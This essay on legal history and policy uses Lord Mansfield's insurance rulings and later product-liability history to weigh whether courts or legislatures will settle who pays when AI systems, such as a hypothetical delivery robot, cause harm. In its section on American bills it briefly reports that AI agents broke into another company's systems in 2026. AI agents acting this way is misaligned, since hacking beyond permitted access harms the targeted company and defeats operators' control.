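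The change would have mattered to Carter if he had lost. Suppose the court had found that he carelessly left out something material, and that Boehm would have charged a premium of 8 per cent rather than 4 had he known it. Boehm would have owed nothing under Mansfield's rule, but under the 2015 Act he would owe £5,000, half the sum insured, because he received half the proper premium.

Since the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, consumers have not had to volunteer information to insurers, only to take reasonable care to answer their questions truthfully. The Act removed the duty of disclosure in *Carter v Boehm* for consumers, but strengthened the insurer's responsibility to ask questions. Mansfield had criticised Boehm in that case for signing without asking anything.

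**Strict warranties.** The Scottish Law Commission (2014) and the Law Commission of England and Wales treat *De Hahn v Hartley* as the classic case on warranties. The insurance policy warranted that a ship would leave Liverpool with "50 hands or upwards". The ship sailed with 46 and took on six more at Anglesey about six hours later, while still in fairly safe waters. It was later captured off the coast of Africa. The court held that the insured had to comply with the warranty literally, so the insurer owed nothing, even though the crew had reached 52 before any loss occurred.

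The rule spread quickly. By 1810 a case report from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania cited *De Hahn* to show that a warranty must be complied with literally, whatever its purpose. The 1906 Act put the rule into statute and specified that the insured could not use as a defence that he had remedied the breach before the loss.

The 2015 Act reversed this. Mance explains that the insurer now escapes liability only for losses that occur, or result from something that happens, between the breach and its remedy. Even then, the insured can recover by showing that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The Commissions thought that under their proposals a court would decide *De Hahn* differently. The insurer's liability would have been suspended for six hours and would have resumed once the extra men came aboard.

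**Indemnity and insurable interest.** A person who could insure a stranger's ship would profit if it sank, and might be tempted to sink it. Parliament banned most such policies on British ships and their cargoes in 1746, but Mansfield's court had to work out what counted as a stake. In *Le Cras v Hughes* it let the captors of a Spanish ship insure it before the Crown had formally awarded it to them. In 1806 Lord Eldon, in the House of Lords, thought that an expectation of this sort was not enough. The principle that the insured must have a stake has lasted very well, though Mansfield's version of it has been less durable.

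**Written promises.** Unless a promise is in a formal deed, English law normally enforces it only if the other party gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. In *Pillans v van Mierop*, a Rotterdam firm had paid money on behalf of an Irish merchant, and a London firm later promised by letter to cover it. The merchant failed and the London firm backed out, arguing that it had received nothing for its promise because the money had already been paid. Mansfield enforced the promise. He thought that courts required consideration only as evidence that a promise was serious, and that a merchant's letter was evidence enough.

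The rule in *Pillans* lasted thirteen years. In *Rann v Hughes* (1778) the House of Lords held that English law recognised only two kinds of promise, those made by formal deed and all others, and that writing a promise down did not create a third. The promise in that case came from the administrator of an estate, so the House could have kept the *Pillans* rule for merchants, but it stated the law broadly enough to end that rule too.

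Like *Pillans*, the ruling of Mansfield's court on copyright did not last. In *Millar v Taylor* (1769) the court held that authors had a perpetual copyright at common law, which the copyright statute of 1710 had not removed. The House of Lords reached the opposite conclusion five years later in *Donaldson v Beckett*. Lord Camden, Mansfield's rival, argued there that judges who invented such a right would be legislating, and would have to settle many further questions, such as whether it covered translations, with no law to guide them.

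The reconstructed argument's third premise, that Mansfield's rules lasted, is therefore true of only some of them. People who cite his record tend to begin with the rules that lasted. Mansfield used much the same methods in *Pillans* and *Millar* as in *Carter v Boehm*, including an appeal to commercial usage, so the methods alone cannot explain why the rule in *Carter* lasted longer.

*Carter* more likely lasted because it conflicted with less existing law. England had almost no insurance law in 1756, whereas *Pillans* conflicted with a general rule of contract and the court in *Millar* had to explain away a statute. Good faith fits this pattern. Mansfield said that it governed every kind of contract, but English law adopted it as a general duty of disclosure only in insurance and a few other special relationships. AI liability looks more like contract law in 1765 than insurance law in 1756,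 because negligence and product liability already cover most of it. A court that extends those doctrines to the delivery robot is more likely to make a lasting rule than one that announces a new principle for AI.

### Good rules and rules that are hard to change

A rule can last because it is good, because people have arranged their affairs around it, or because nobody with the power to change it gets round to doing so. The rules that lasted therefore do not all reflect equally well on the judge who made them.

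The insurable interest requirement has probably lasted on its merits. People who insure a ship or a neighbour's house in which they have no stake are as tempted to sink it or burn it down as they were in 1782, and a legislature starting from scratch would presumably ban such policies again.

Reliance is a reasonable ground for keeping a rule, but it does not show that the rule was the best choice. Once insurers have priced their policies and printed their forms on the basis of strict warranties, a judge who changes the rule upsets bargains already made. Lord Halsbury's 1898 argument was essentially about reliance, and it would have supported the opposite rule equally well if *De Hahn* had gone the other way.

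According to a history on i-law, strict warranties were originally meant to define the risk that the underwriter was taking on. An underwriter in London could not monitor a ship in the Atlantic, and a rule of exact compliance avoided disputes over whether four missing sailors had mattered. *Remedying the remedies* gives the orthodox modern defence of the rule, that it would be unbusinesslike to make the insurer pay the claim and then seek damages for the breach. The article calls this a false choice, because contract law has since developed other remedies.

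By the twentieth century, the rule seems unlikely to have survived on merit. A government law reform committee recommended changing insurance law in 1957. The Law Commission said in 1980 that reform had been "too long delayed", but Parliament took another 35 years to pass a general act. When the Commissions consulted the market, the vast majority of respondents from all sides agreed that the law of warranties needed reform, including bodies representing insurers, whom the rule favoured. New Zealand, Australia and several other places had copied the 1906 Act, and many of them changed their law well before Britain did.

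The 2014 final report of the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart argues for reform on the ground that the insurance market had changed since Mansfield's day. The market was then a small group of individuals who dealt face to face. Seventy-nine underwriters formed the Society of Lloyd's in 1771. By 2010 companies supplied 95 per cent of the capital there, and insurers relied on systems and data analysis. Mansfield and his successors had developed their principles when the insured knew his business and the insurer did not. They had meant to protect a young industry from exploitation, but the protection remained after the industry had matured.

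The Commissions also thought the remedies were disproportionate. An insurer could refuse to pay for a flood because the burglar alarm had been broken, even if the policyholder had repaired it before the flood. Insurers rarely went that far, but they could use the threat to bargain a claim down. Some relied on a technical breach when they suspected a policyholder of fraud but could not prove it. A statement on a proposal form that the answers were the "basis of the contract" could turn every answer into a warranty, so in theory a wrong address was enough to defeat a claim. A judge complained about such clauses in 1908, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2013 that they were still valid.

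Parliament accepted most of these recommendations. According to the Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law*, the main provisions came into force in August 2016. By then, *De Hahn*'s rule had lasted 230 years, including nearly sixty after an official committee advised changing the law.

The Commissions mostly blame the 1906 Act for those sixty years. "Codification is a one-way street", they write, since only Parliament can amend a statute, and it seldom finds time for insurance. Mance agrees that the Act was something of a constraint, and sees much merit in cautious case-by-case development. Sir Mackenzie Chalmers, who drafted the Act, knew that lawyers would feel constrained by a code, but thought it "cheaper to legislate than to litigate", because business suffers while the courts settle a disputed point.

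The Act was only part of the problem, however, because it applied only to marine insurance. The rules for fire, burglary and all other insurance were still common law, and from 1966 the House of Lords could have changed them by overruling its own decisions. But over the next half century, courts made only minor changes. They treated the Act as a statement of the common law for all insurance and softened the results in particular cases with what the Commissions call creative reasoning, which helped some policyholders but made the law harder to predict.

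### An early rule for an early machine

Mansfield's 1782 remark about general rules applies fairly strongly to AI. The insurance market took two centuries to outgrow the conditions behind *De Hahn*, but AI systems can change substantially between an accident and the trial.

Suppose the pedestrian's case reaches the highest court of an American state, which holds that a grocer takes reasonable care only if an employee watches each robot by video and can stop it. The rule is sensible while robots misread dropped kerbs every week. Insurers write the requirement into their policies, the grocer hires forty watchers, and the grocer and the developer agree by contract who pays them. Six years later the robots make fewer mistakes than the watchers, who cause accidents by stopping robots in the middle of crossings. But a grocer takes a legal risk only if it dismisses its watchers, so few firms will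 volunteer to be the test case.

By then the rule would be settled and durable, and it would also be injuring people. It would have lasted for similar reasons to strict warranties, but it would have been useful for less time before it started causing harm.

Courts can reduce this danger by stating rules more generally. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, argues that judges have to state principles flexibly enough to fit later cases they cannot foresee. If the court had required the grocer only to take the precautions its robots' known faults called for, the grocer could have stopped using watchers as soon as the robots no longer needed them. This may be why the broad principle of *Carter v Boehm* is still recognisable in the 2015 Act, while the exact rule of *De Hahn* is not.

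General rules also create uncertainty, though. The Commissions complained that the duty of disclosure was so wide and undefined that policyholders could rarely be sure they had complied. An insurer pricing cover for a fleet of robots would have the same trouble with "the precautions that known faults call for". Mansfield wanted rules that were both principled and certain, but when technology is changing quickly, a court may have to give up some of one to get the other.

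### Do vivid cases make bad rules?

A first ruling may also be wrong on the day the court makes it. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that the facts of a real dispute can mislead judges making a rule as easily as help them. Common lawyers usually consider those facts an advantage because they keep judges from theorising in the abstract.

A court makes a rule while deciding one case, but the rule will govern thousands of others, so the judges need a fair idea of what those others are like. They have one set of facts before them in great detail, and an injured person. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so the judges are likely to overestimate how closely other cases resemble this one. If this case is unusual, they will make a rule that suits it but fits the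 rest badly.

If the first robot case to reach an appeal court involves an injured child and a robot that had failed the same test three times, the judges may well impose duties that make little sense for ordinary accidents, such as a scraped shin. Legislators can make the same mistake after a notorious accident, but they do not have to write their rule while deciding who wins a particular lawsuit.

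Mansfield's record gives Schauer only mixed support. *Carter v Boehm* is a good test because its policy was, in Pearson's words, "anything other than standard", so if Schauer is right, it should have produced a peculiar rule. Mansfield avoided this by reasoning first from the ordinary relationship between insured and underwriter, and only then turning to the fort. Yet the case arguably did some harm to later law, since the limits on the duty of disclosure that saved Carter did not stop the duty from becoming the weapon for insurers that the Commissions described.

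*De Hahn* does not fit the theory. Its facts strongly favoured the insured, because the breach was trivial, lasted six hours and did no apparent harm. Judges swayed by the case in front of them would have made a lenient rule. The court made a harsh one, and the trouble came from paying too little attention to the particular facts.

The standard reply to Schauer is that a common-law court does not have to get a rule right the first time. A later court can distinguish the earlier case, leaving it in force but finding a relevant difference in the facts. In the robot example, a judge could say that the duty to employ watchers applied to robots that misread kerbs, and that the new model reads them correctly. Williams (2007), in *Early Modern Judges and the Practice of Precedent*, observes that even where stare decisis operates, past cases seldom constrain judges, because lawyers distinguish the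 ones they dislike.

A court can also narrow a precedent by restating what it decided. Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, separates the rule that explains a result, which binds later courts, from the further reasoning behind it, which does not. Where that line falls can depend on how broadly a later court states the rule. Our imaginary state court might say it had only ever required a watcher for a fleet with that particular error rate.

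Finally, the highest court can overrule the case. The House of Lords gave itself this power in 1966, while warning of the danger of disturbing contracts and settlements made under the old law. It used the power openly in 14 cases up to 2009, by Burrows's count, and the Supreme Court that replaced it had done so in three more by March 2024. Both courts also overruled some decisions without mentioning the power.

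These methods work, but they are slow and have drawbacks. When courts rely on distinguishing for too long, exceptions can accumulate until nobody can state the rule with confidence, as happened with insurance warranties. Overruling leaves a clearer rule, but somebody has to bring the right case and pay to take it to the Supreme Court, which must then agree to hear it. In the year before Burrows spoke, the court agreed for about a quarter of applicants.

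Two of Burrows's examples come from negligence, the field most likely to govern the robot. In 1929 the House of Lords held that an occupier of land owed trespassers no duty of care. It overruled that decision in 1972, in the case of a six-year-old boy who wandered through a broken fence onto an electric railway. *Anns v Merton* held that council building inspectors owed tenants a duty of care for the economic loss caused by defective foundations. The House overruled it about 13 years later, which was quick for the common law, but few of the robots on the pavement at the time of a first ruling would still be in service after 13 years.

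## Speed: courts and legislatures compared

Premise 6 of the argument is that legislatures will be slower than courts to settle who pays for harm from AI. Thirteen years is a long time to live with a mistaken rule about robots, but a legislature may take that long to produce any rule. Whether the premise is true depends a good deal on which events mark the beginning and end of the time being measured.

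### How to time a court and a statute

Suppose the pedestrian's accident happens in 2027. A trial judge might decide in 2029 that the developer owed her a duty of care, and the state's highest court might confirm this in 2032. Most other states might not agree until 2045. These dates are invented but would not be unusual for tort law. The courts could fairly be said to have taken two years, five years or eighteen, depending on whether we measure to the first ruling, to a rule binding across a jurisdiction, or to broad agreement between jurisdictions.

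A legislature enacts a proposed statute, the statute starts to apply to disputes (often a year or more later), and courts eventually interpret it. A proposal has less force than a court's first ruling, which at least decides one person's claim. Once a statute applies, it is much closer to a binding rule, and it gets there without waiting for the right case to reach the appeal courts. But if the statute requires the grocer to take "reasonable measures", the pedestrian's judge faces much the same question as before, and firms cannot be sure of the answer until courts interpret the phrase.

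A rule cannot be settled until it is binding, so the fairest comparison is usually between the date a court's rule bound a whole jurisdiction and the date a statute began to apply, with some allowance for the time needed to interpret a vague statute. Both measurements should also start from the same event. Timing legislatures from the invention of a technology but courts from the day a victim sued makes legislatures look slow by comparison.

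### Insurance from 1754

Mansfield's achievement is usually measured from *Fitzgerald v Pole* in 1754 to Blackstone's praise of the new insurance decisions, which came within fifteen years. Parliament did not codify those decisions until 1906, nearly 140 years after Blackstone praised them.

Fifteen years is fast for a whole branch of law to develop, and single rules could come faster. In *Carter v Boehm*, the King's Bench announced its rule on disclosure six years after the insured fort fell. Because the full court decided the point, its first clear ruling was already close to binding. Agreement abroad took longer, even between places that shared a legal tradition. For example, the Pennsylvania report that cites *De Hahn v Hartley* came 24 years after the decision.

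Counting from 1754 makes the courts look faster than they were, however. London merchants had been insuring ships since the sixteenth century. Thomson's *John Vincent's Reading at Gray's Inn, 1668/9* describes a senior barrister's lecture on the insurance statute of 1601. Marine insurance was then a newer area of practice, "largely uninformed by statute, common law precedent or reference works". If the count starts with that statute, the common law took about 168 years to reach the state that Blackstone admired.

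Both figures are correct, because the courts did very little about insurance for a century and a half and then developed most of the law in fifteen years, once Mansfield's procedure was in place. A forecast of AI liability based on the shorter figure assumes that today's courts have already reached their equivalent of 1756, but they could still be in the slow period, at their equivalent of 1668.

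### What Parliament had already done

In *Bubbles, Taxes, and Interests*, Rawlings objects that the usual history understates Parliament's role. Four statutes from before or during Mansfield's time give that objection a good deal of support.

The act of 1601 put eight "grave and discreet merchants" on the bench of its short-lived insurance court, beside the judge of the Admiralty, the Recorder of London and four other lawyers. Parliament therefore thought of using merchants' knowledge long before Mansfield relied on special juries.

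The Bubble Act of 1720 allowed the Crown to charter two companies to sell marine insurance and barred every other company and partnership from the business, but individuals could still underwrite on their own account. This is a large part of why the typical insurer in Mansfield's cases was an individual like Charles Boehm, and why Lloyd's coffee house grew into a market. Parliament had helped create the market of individuals that the Law Commissions later blamed for the strictness of Mansfield's rules.

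Parliament acted before Mansfield's court on insuring ships without a stake in them. The Marine Insurance Act 1745, which took effect in 1746, banned the practice, along with most reinsurance, while Mansfield was still Solicitor General. When his court decided in *Le Cras v Hughes* (1782) what counted as a stake, it was interpreting an act that was 36 years old.

The Life Assurance Act 1774 extended the stake requirement to policies on people's lives and other events. Speculators had been taking out policies on the lives of public figures. Four years later, in *Roebuck v Hammerton* (1778), Mansfield's court applied the act to a policy on whether the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat who had lived as both a man and a woman, was male or female.

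Parliament decided who could sell insurance and what people could insure, and it tried to decide which court should hear insurance disputes. It did not legislate on what the insured and the underwriter owed each other until 1906. Merchants settled some of the other rules themselves. In 1779, for example, Lloyd's adopted a standard form of marine policy, which underwriters used for two centuries.

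Rawlings's criticism therefore defeats the claim that the courts came first in insurance law generally. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that they came first on the parties' duties, which is the part of the history that resembles AI liability. But the 1720 act shows that a legislature can shape liability rules without mentioning liability, by deciding what kind of firm will come before the courts.

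### Products and cars: the courts go first

American product liability is probably the argument's strongest modern example. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, says the system arose "for the most part, without even a single law passing".

In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's car collapsed and the car threw him out. He had bought it from a dealer, and under the traditional rule a maker of ordinary goods owed a duty of care only to its own customers, but New York's highest court let him sue Buick for negligence. In *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Company* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The Supreme Court of California upheld her award by inferring that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wrote separately that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody could show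 negligence.

No other judge joined that opinion, and it had no legal force. Nineteen years later, in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user on the forehead. Traynor wrote for a unanimous court, and strict liability for defective products became the law of California. The next year, in *Vandermark v Ford Motor Company*, the court held that a car dealer could not escape strict liability by restricting its obligations in the sales contract. The American Law Institute put the principle into section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965, and by the mid-1970s most states had adopted some version of it, though a few, including Virginia and North Carolina, never did.

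The time courts took to adopt strict liability is better measured from *Escola*, where Traynor's separate opinion publicly proposed a rule that did not yet bind anyone, the closest thing a court has to a bill. It took another 19 years for the rule to become binding in one state, with *Greenman*, and roughly a dozen more for broad agreement. Counting the 47 years from *MacPherson* to *Greenman* would be misleading, because *MacPherson* decided a different question, whether a negligent manufacturer was liable to people it had no contract with, and settled it at once for New York.

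Europe made a similar change by legislation, which allows an unusually close comparison. In 1976 the European Commission proposed a directive on defective products, a type of European law that member states have to write into their own national law. The Council adopted it in 1985, and the Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the EU's rules from that year. Member states had until 1988 to comply, but France took until 1998. Europe's legislators took 12 years from proposal to application, while California's judges took 19. But Californians had the rule 25 years before Europeans, and the Commission could study more than a decade of American experience before drafting its proposal.

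American legislatures could have acted in 1944 but mostly did not. A new rule would have helped future accident victims, who do not lobby because they do not know they will be injured. Manufacturers did fairly well under the old rule and had no reason to ask for a new one. They lobbied state legislatures in large numbers only after the courts had changed the law against them.

English law on car accidents also came from judges, although Parliament had been quick to regulate cars. It raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896 and 20 in 1903, without saying who should pay when a careful driver hurt someone. Early decisions on steam traction engines had imposed strict liability. In *Wing v London General Omnibus Company* (1908), where a motor bus skidded on a greasy road and injured a passenger, the Court of Appeal held that she had to prove negligence. That has been the general rule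 for English road accidents ever since. A legislature can evidently regulate how people use a machine quickly and still leave compensation to the courts for decades.

### Websites, asbestos and reactors: the legislature steps in

In May 1995 a trial judge in New York decided *Stratton Oakmont v Prodigy*. An anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service, had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The judge held that Prodigy could be liable for libel as a publisher of the message, largely because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier a federal judge had reached the opposite result for CompuServe, which did not moderate. Together the rulings gave online services a reason to stop removing offensive posts.

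Two members of Congress introduced a bill within weeks of the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling. It became section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996, less than nine months after the ruling, and it protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. A federal appeal court gave the statute its first major interpretation in November 1997. *Stratton Oakmont* had bound no other court, so Congress replaced the common law on this subject before the courts had established a binding rule.

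British asbestos law shows the same pattern. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer, but science cannot establish which employer's asbestos caused a particular worker's disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), which Mance calls a "bold" common-law decision, the House of Lords let victims recover damages from any employer that had negligently exposed them. In May 2006, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer's liability to its own share of the damages. Parliament reversed that limit in July, in the Compensation Act 2006. Legislatures seem to act fastest when a court has just ruled, an organised group objects, and the remedy fits in a clause or two.

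With nuclear power, by contrast, Congress had no ruling to reverse. It first allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954. Insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover per plant, while a government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Reactor makers warned that they would not build on those terms. The Price–Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957, made operators buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. It passed a month before a fire at the Windscale reactor in England released radioactive material, and three months before America's first large civilian nuclear power station started up.

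Although the statute settled how much money would be available and where it would come from, it left state tort law to decide whether an operator was liable at all. Congress narrowed that gap in 1966 by requiring operators to waive many of their defences after a major accident.

Legislators moved early because the potential defendants wanted them to. A few companies needed to know their maximum loss before they invested, and they could explain this to Congress directly. The same motive appears in Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, one of the earliest statutes on liability for automated machines. The Act makes the insurer pay, without proof of fault, when an approved self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Parliament passed it before any qualifying car was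 on British roads. The Act would not help the pedestrian, because it does not cover pavement robots.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a broadly similar bargain for AI developers. They could submit to oversight by government-authorised private bodies and in exchange be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of AI. Ball excludes robots and self-driving cars, for which he tentatively thinks existing law is adequate.

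### Two European directives

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. Only one became law.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces the 1985 one and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. That is a little over four years after the directive was proposed. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

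If the pedestrian's accident happened in Lyon, with a robot sold in January 2027, she could claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and also from the developer if its AI system was the defective component. She would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. But a court could order the companies to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect or a causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult. Judges will have to decide what "excessively difficult" means. The EU's Court of Justice gave its first substantial reading of the 1985 directive in 1997, nine years after the deadline for applying it, so the new presumptions may stay uncertain well into the 2030s.

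The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant for cases the product rules do not cover, where victims rely on national fault-based law. Like those rules, it would have helped victims get evidence and prove causation. As Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a replacement. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, already gives Europe a full rulebook.

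The AI Act mostly regulates how companies build, test and monitor their systems, much as the speed limits of 1896 and 1903 regulated how people drove. It does not give an injured pedestrian a claim for damages. The act also shows why a measure of legislative speed should not stop at enactment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that the Commission gained the power to enforce the act's duties for general-purpose AI in August 2026, a year after they began to apply. According to Stanciuc, later amendments delayed a core part of the act.

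A new liability proposal would have to go through the whole legislative process. If the Commission made one in early 2027 and it moved as fast as the Product Liability Directive, it would apply in 2031.

### American statutes and bills

A legislature can act quickly if it attempts very little, as California's did with AB 316. A member of the state assembly introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the robot case, neither the grocer nor the developer could argue that the robot had made its own decision to swerve. They could still argue that they took reasonable care, that they could not have foreseen the swerve, or that the pedestrian stepped in front of the robot. Even without the statute, it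 is doubtful that any California court would have accepted the defence it forbids.

Broader state bills have made less progress. Vermont's *H.792*, on liability standards for AI developers and deployers, went to a House committee on 28 January 2026, and the legislature recorded no further action that spring.

Members of Congress have made many proposals, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design and failure to warn, among others. Deployers could be liable for modifying or misusing a system, but could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. So the grocer might be dismissed from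 the pedestrian's lawsuit if the developer was available and could pay her.

Several more proposals followed in 2026, some within months of a reported incident. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan put forward the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties, who would presumably include the pedestrian, to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) had already published a model bill for legislators to adopt, which would impose strict liability for catastrophic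 harm from the most powerful AI systems.

Other federal proposals would pre-empt, or override, state law. Their wording matters because most American tort law is state law made by state judges. A draft that Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released in June would override state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But it expressly leaves the common law and other generally applicable laws alone, according to The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026). Trahan's FRONTIER Act, from July, would similarly preserve generally applicable laws while stopping states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

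Either text, if Congress passed it, would restrict state legislatures but leave state courts free to keep deciding AI liability cases. The first binding American rules on AI liability would then be more likely to come from judges, though only because Congress had restricted state legislatures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate negotiations over a third proposal, a federal duty of care for developers that would override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether "state AI laws" would include a state court's ruling on what reasonable care requires of an AI developer.

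### A timeline and its fair comparisons

The dates below follow each rule from the first ruling or formal proposal. For *Escola*, Traynor's separate opinion counts as the proposal.

| Rule | Made mainly by | First ruling or proposal | Binding in one jurisdiction | Broad agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English marine insurance | Courts | 1754 | By about 1769 | American courts were following leading rules by 1810 |
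| Strict product liability, United States | Courts | 1944 | 1963 (California) | Mid-1970s |
| Strict product liability, Europe | Legislature | 1976 | 1988 | 1998, when France complied |
| Online publishing, United States | Legislature | 1995 | 1996 | Immediate, since the act is federal |
| Nuclear accidents, United States | Legislature | 1956 | 1957 | 1960s, through international conventions |
| Defective AI products, European Union | Legislature | 2022 | December 2026 | December 2026, if member states comply on time |
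| Ban on the "AI did it" defence, California | Legislature | January 2025 | January 2026 | None yet |
| Federal AI liability, United States | Legislature | 2025 | None yet | None yet |

The two histories of strict product liability offer the fairest comparison, since the rules are similar and both had to spread across many jurisdictions. Neither courts nor legislatures were clearly faster, because courts acted earlier but legislators moved more quickly once they had started.

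Comparing AB 316 with the Product Liability Directive is less fair, because California took a year to remove one defence while the EU took four to rewrite the conditions for compensation in 27 countries. Comparing the directive with the earliest AI rulings would be equally unfair. In February 2024, almost three years before the directive's deadline, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. But the tribunal was deciding one passenger's small claim, and no other court had to follow its decision.

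Legislatures should also be judged by the proposals they failed to pass. The AI Liability Directive took more than two years and produced no rule, and most of the bills in Congress will probably produce none either. Courts also fail to produce rules, but their failures are harder to count because a claim that settles before judgment leaves no withdrawn proposal behind.

Courts and legislatures also affect each other's speed. After a dam burst at Holmfirth in Yorkshire in 1852 and killed dozens of people, Parliament began to authorise new reservoirs only if their owners accepted liability for a burst. A proposal to make this a general requirement lapsed in 1867, the year after an appeal court held in *Rylands v Fletcher* that a reservoir owner could be liable without negligence. The ruling may well have made legislation seem less urgent. *Stratton Oakmont*, by contrast, made legislation seem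 more urgent to Congress. A forecast for AI therefore has to cover both when the first important ruling will come and how legislators will respond to it.

Premise 6 is too broad. It is already wrong about injuries from defective AI products in the EU, where the legislature chose the rule before courts had built up much case law, and about self-driving cars in Britain. It looks more secure for negligence claims in American states, where nobody has enacted a general rule and the main House drafts on pre-emption would leave the common law in place. But it could soon be wrong there too. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation on company liability, among other subjects, for when they take control in January.

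## Custom as a standard when the victims are strangers

If American state courts decide who pays for AI accidents before legislators do, they will need a source for the rule. Mansfield's court could often start with merchants' existing practices. AI companies have practices too, and a company that injures someone will usually argue that it followed them. Premise 4 credits Mansfield's success to a method other courts can copy, so it matters whether the method works when the injured person is outside the trade.

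### Why merchants could live with their own customs

Many underwriters in Mansfield's London were merchants who also bought insurance for their own cargoes. A practice that cheated the insured would eventually have cheated them too, so they had little reason to want one that heavily favored underwriters.

Underwriters and shipowners also made new contracts regularly. If a court held that underwriters had to pay when a ship called at Madeira, an underwriter who disliked the ruling could raise his premium or require a direct voyage in his next policy. The shipowner could accept the new terms or try another underwriter. A mistaken ruling was therefore fairly easy to correct, at least in principle, though the long survival of strict warranties suggests that traders do not always bother.

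The pedestrian whose hip the delivery robot broke can do none of this. She will never run a fleet of robots, and she has no contract with the grocer through which she could demand a better sensor or a lower price. A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted fraudster is in the same position, and may never have used the chatbot. If every developer lets its chatbot answer questions about named people without checking the facts, that custom is evidence of what developers find convenient, but not evidence that the people described have accepted the risk.

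This suggests that custom deserves weight as a standard only where the people who bear the loss helped to form it. One reason is that it would be unfair to let a group of firms give itself permission to injure other people. The other is that the firms' custom may not show which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a better kerb sensor costs £300 a year per robot and prevents £1,000 of injuries to pedestrians. If the law does not make grocers pay for those injuries, each grocer saves £300 per robot by leaving the sensor off, and a court that inspected their fleets would find a uniform custom of doing so. That custom would be easy to prove but a bad guide to reasonable care, because nobody who stood to lose the £1,000 took part in the decision.

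Outsiders sometimes influence a custom indirectly. Most drivers are also pedestrians, so driving customs partly reflect the interests of both. And if courts already make grocers pay for injuries, a grocer that leaves off the sensor loses £1,000 to save £300, so the industry's practice will probably improve. But that practice is only as good as the liability rule behind it, so a court that is still choosing the rule cannot derive it from the practice.

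### The Zong

One of the insurance disputes Mansfield heard was about the killing of people whose only part in the trade was as its victims.

In August 1781 the slave ship *Zong* left Accra for Jamaica with 442 enslaved Africans on board, more than twice as many as it could safely carry. A Liverpool syndicate led by William Gregson owned the ship, and another Liverpool syndicate had insured it and the captives for £8,000, valuing each person at £30. In late November the crew sighted Jamaica, mistook it for Hispaniola and sailed past. When they discovered the error, they were short of water and a long way downwind of the island. Over several days from 29 November, the crew threw more than 130 people into the sea, beginning with 54 women and children. Ten more people jumped. The *Zong* reached Jamaica on 22 December with 208 captives alive and 420 gallons of water still on board.

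The owners claimed on their insurance. Owners bore the loss if captives died of disease, but insurers paid if a captain had to throw part of a cargo overboard to save the rest. The owners argued that this was what had happened, and the insurers refused to pay. Mansfield tried the case with a jury at the Guildhall in March 1783. The only witness was a passenger named Robert Stubbs, and the jury found for the owners. The abolitionist Granville Sharp hired a secretary to record the later hearing. According to that record, Mansfield said the jury had treated the case "as if Horses had been thrown over board", and that "it shocks one very much".

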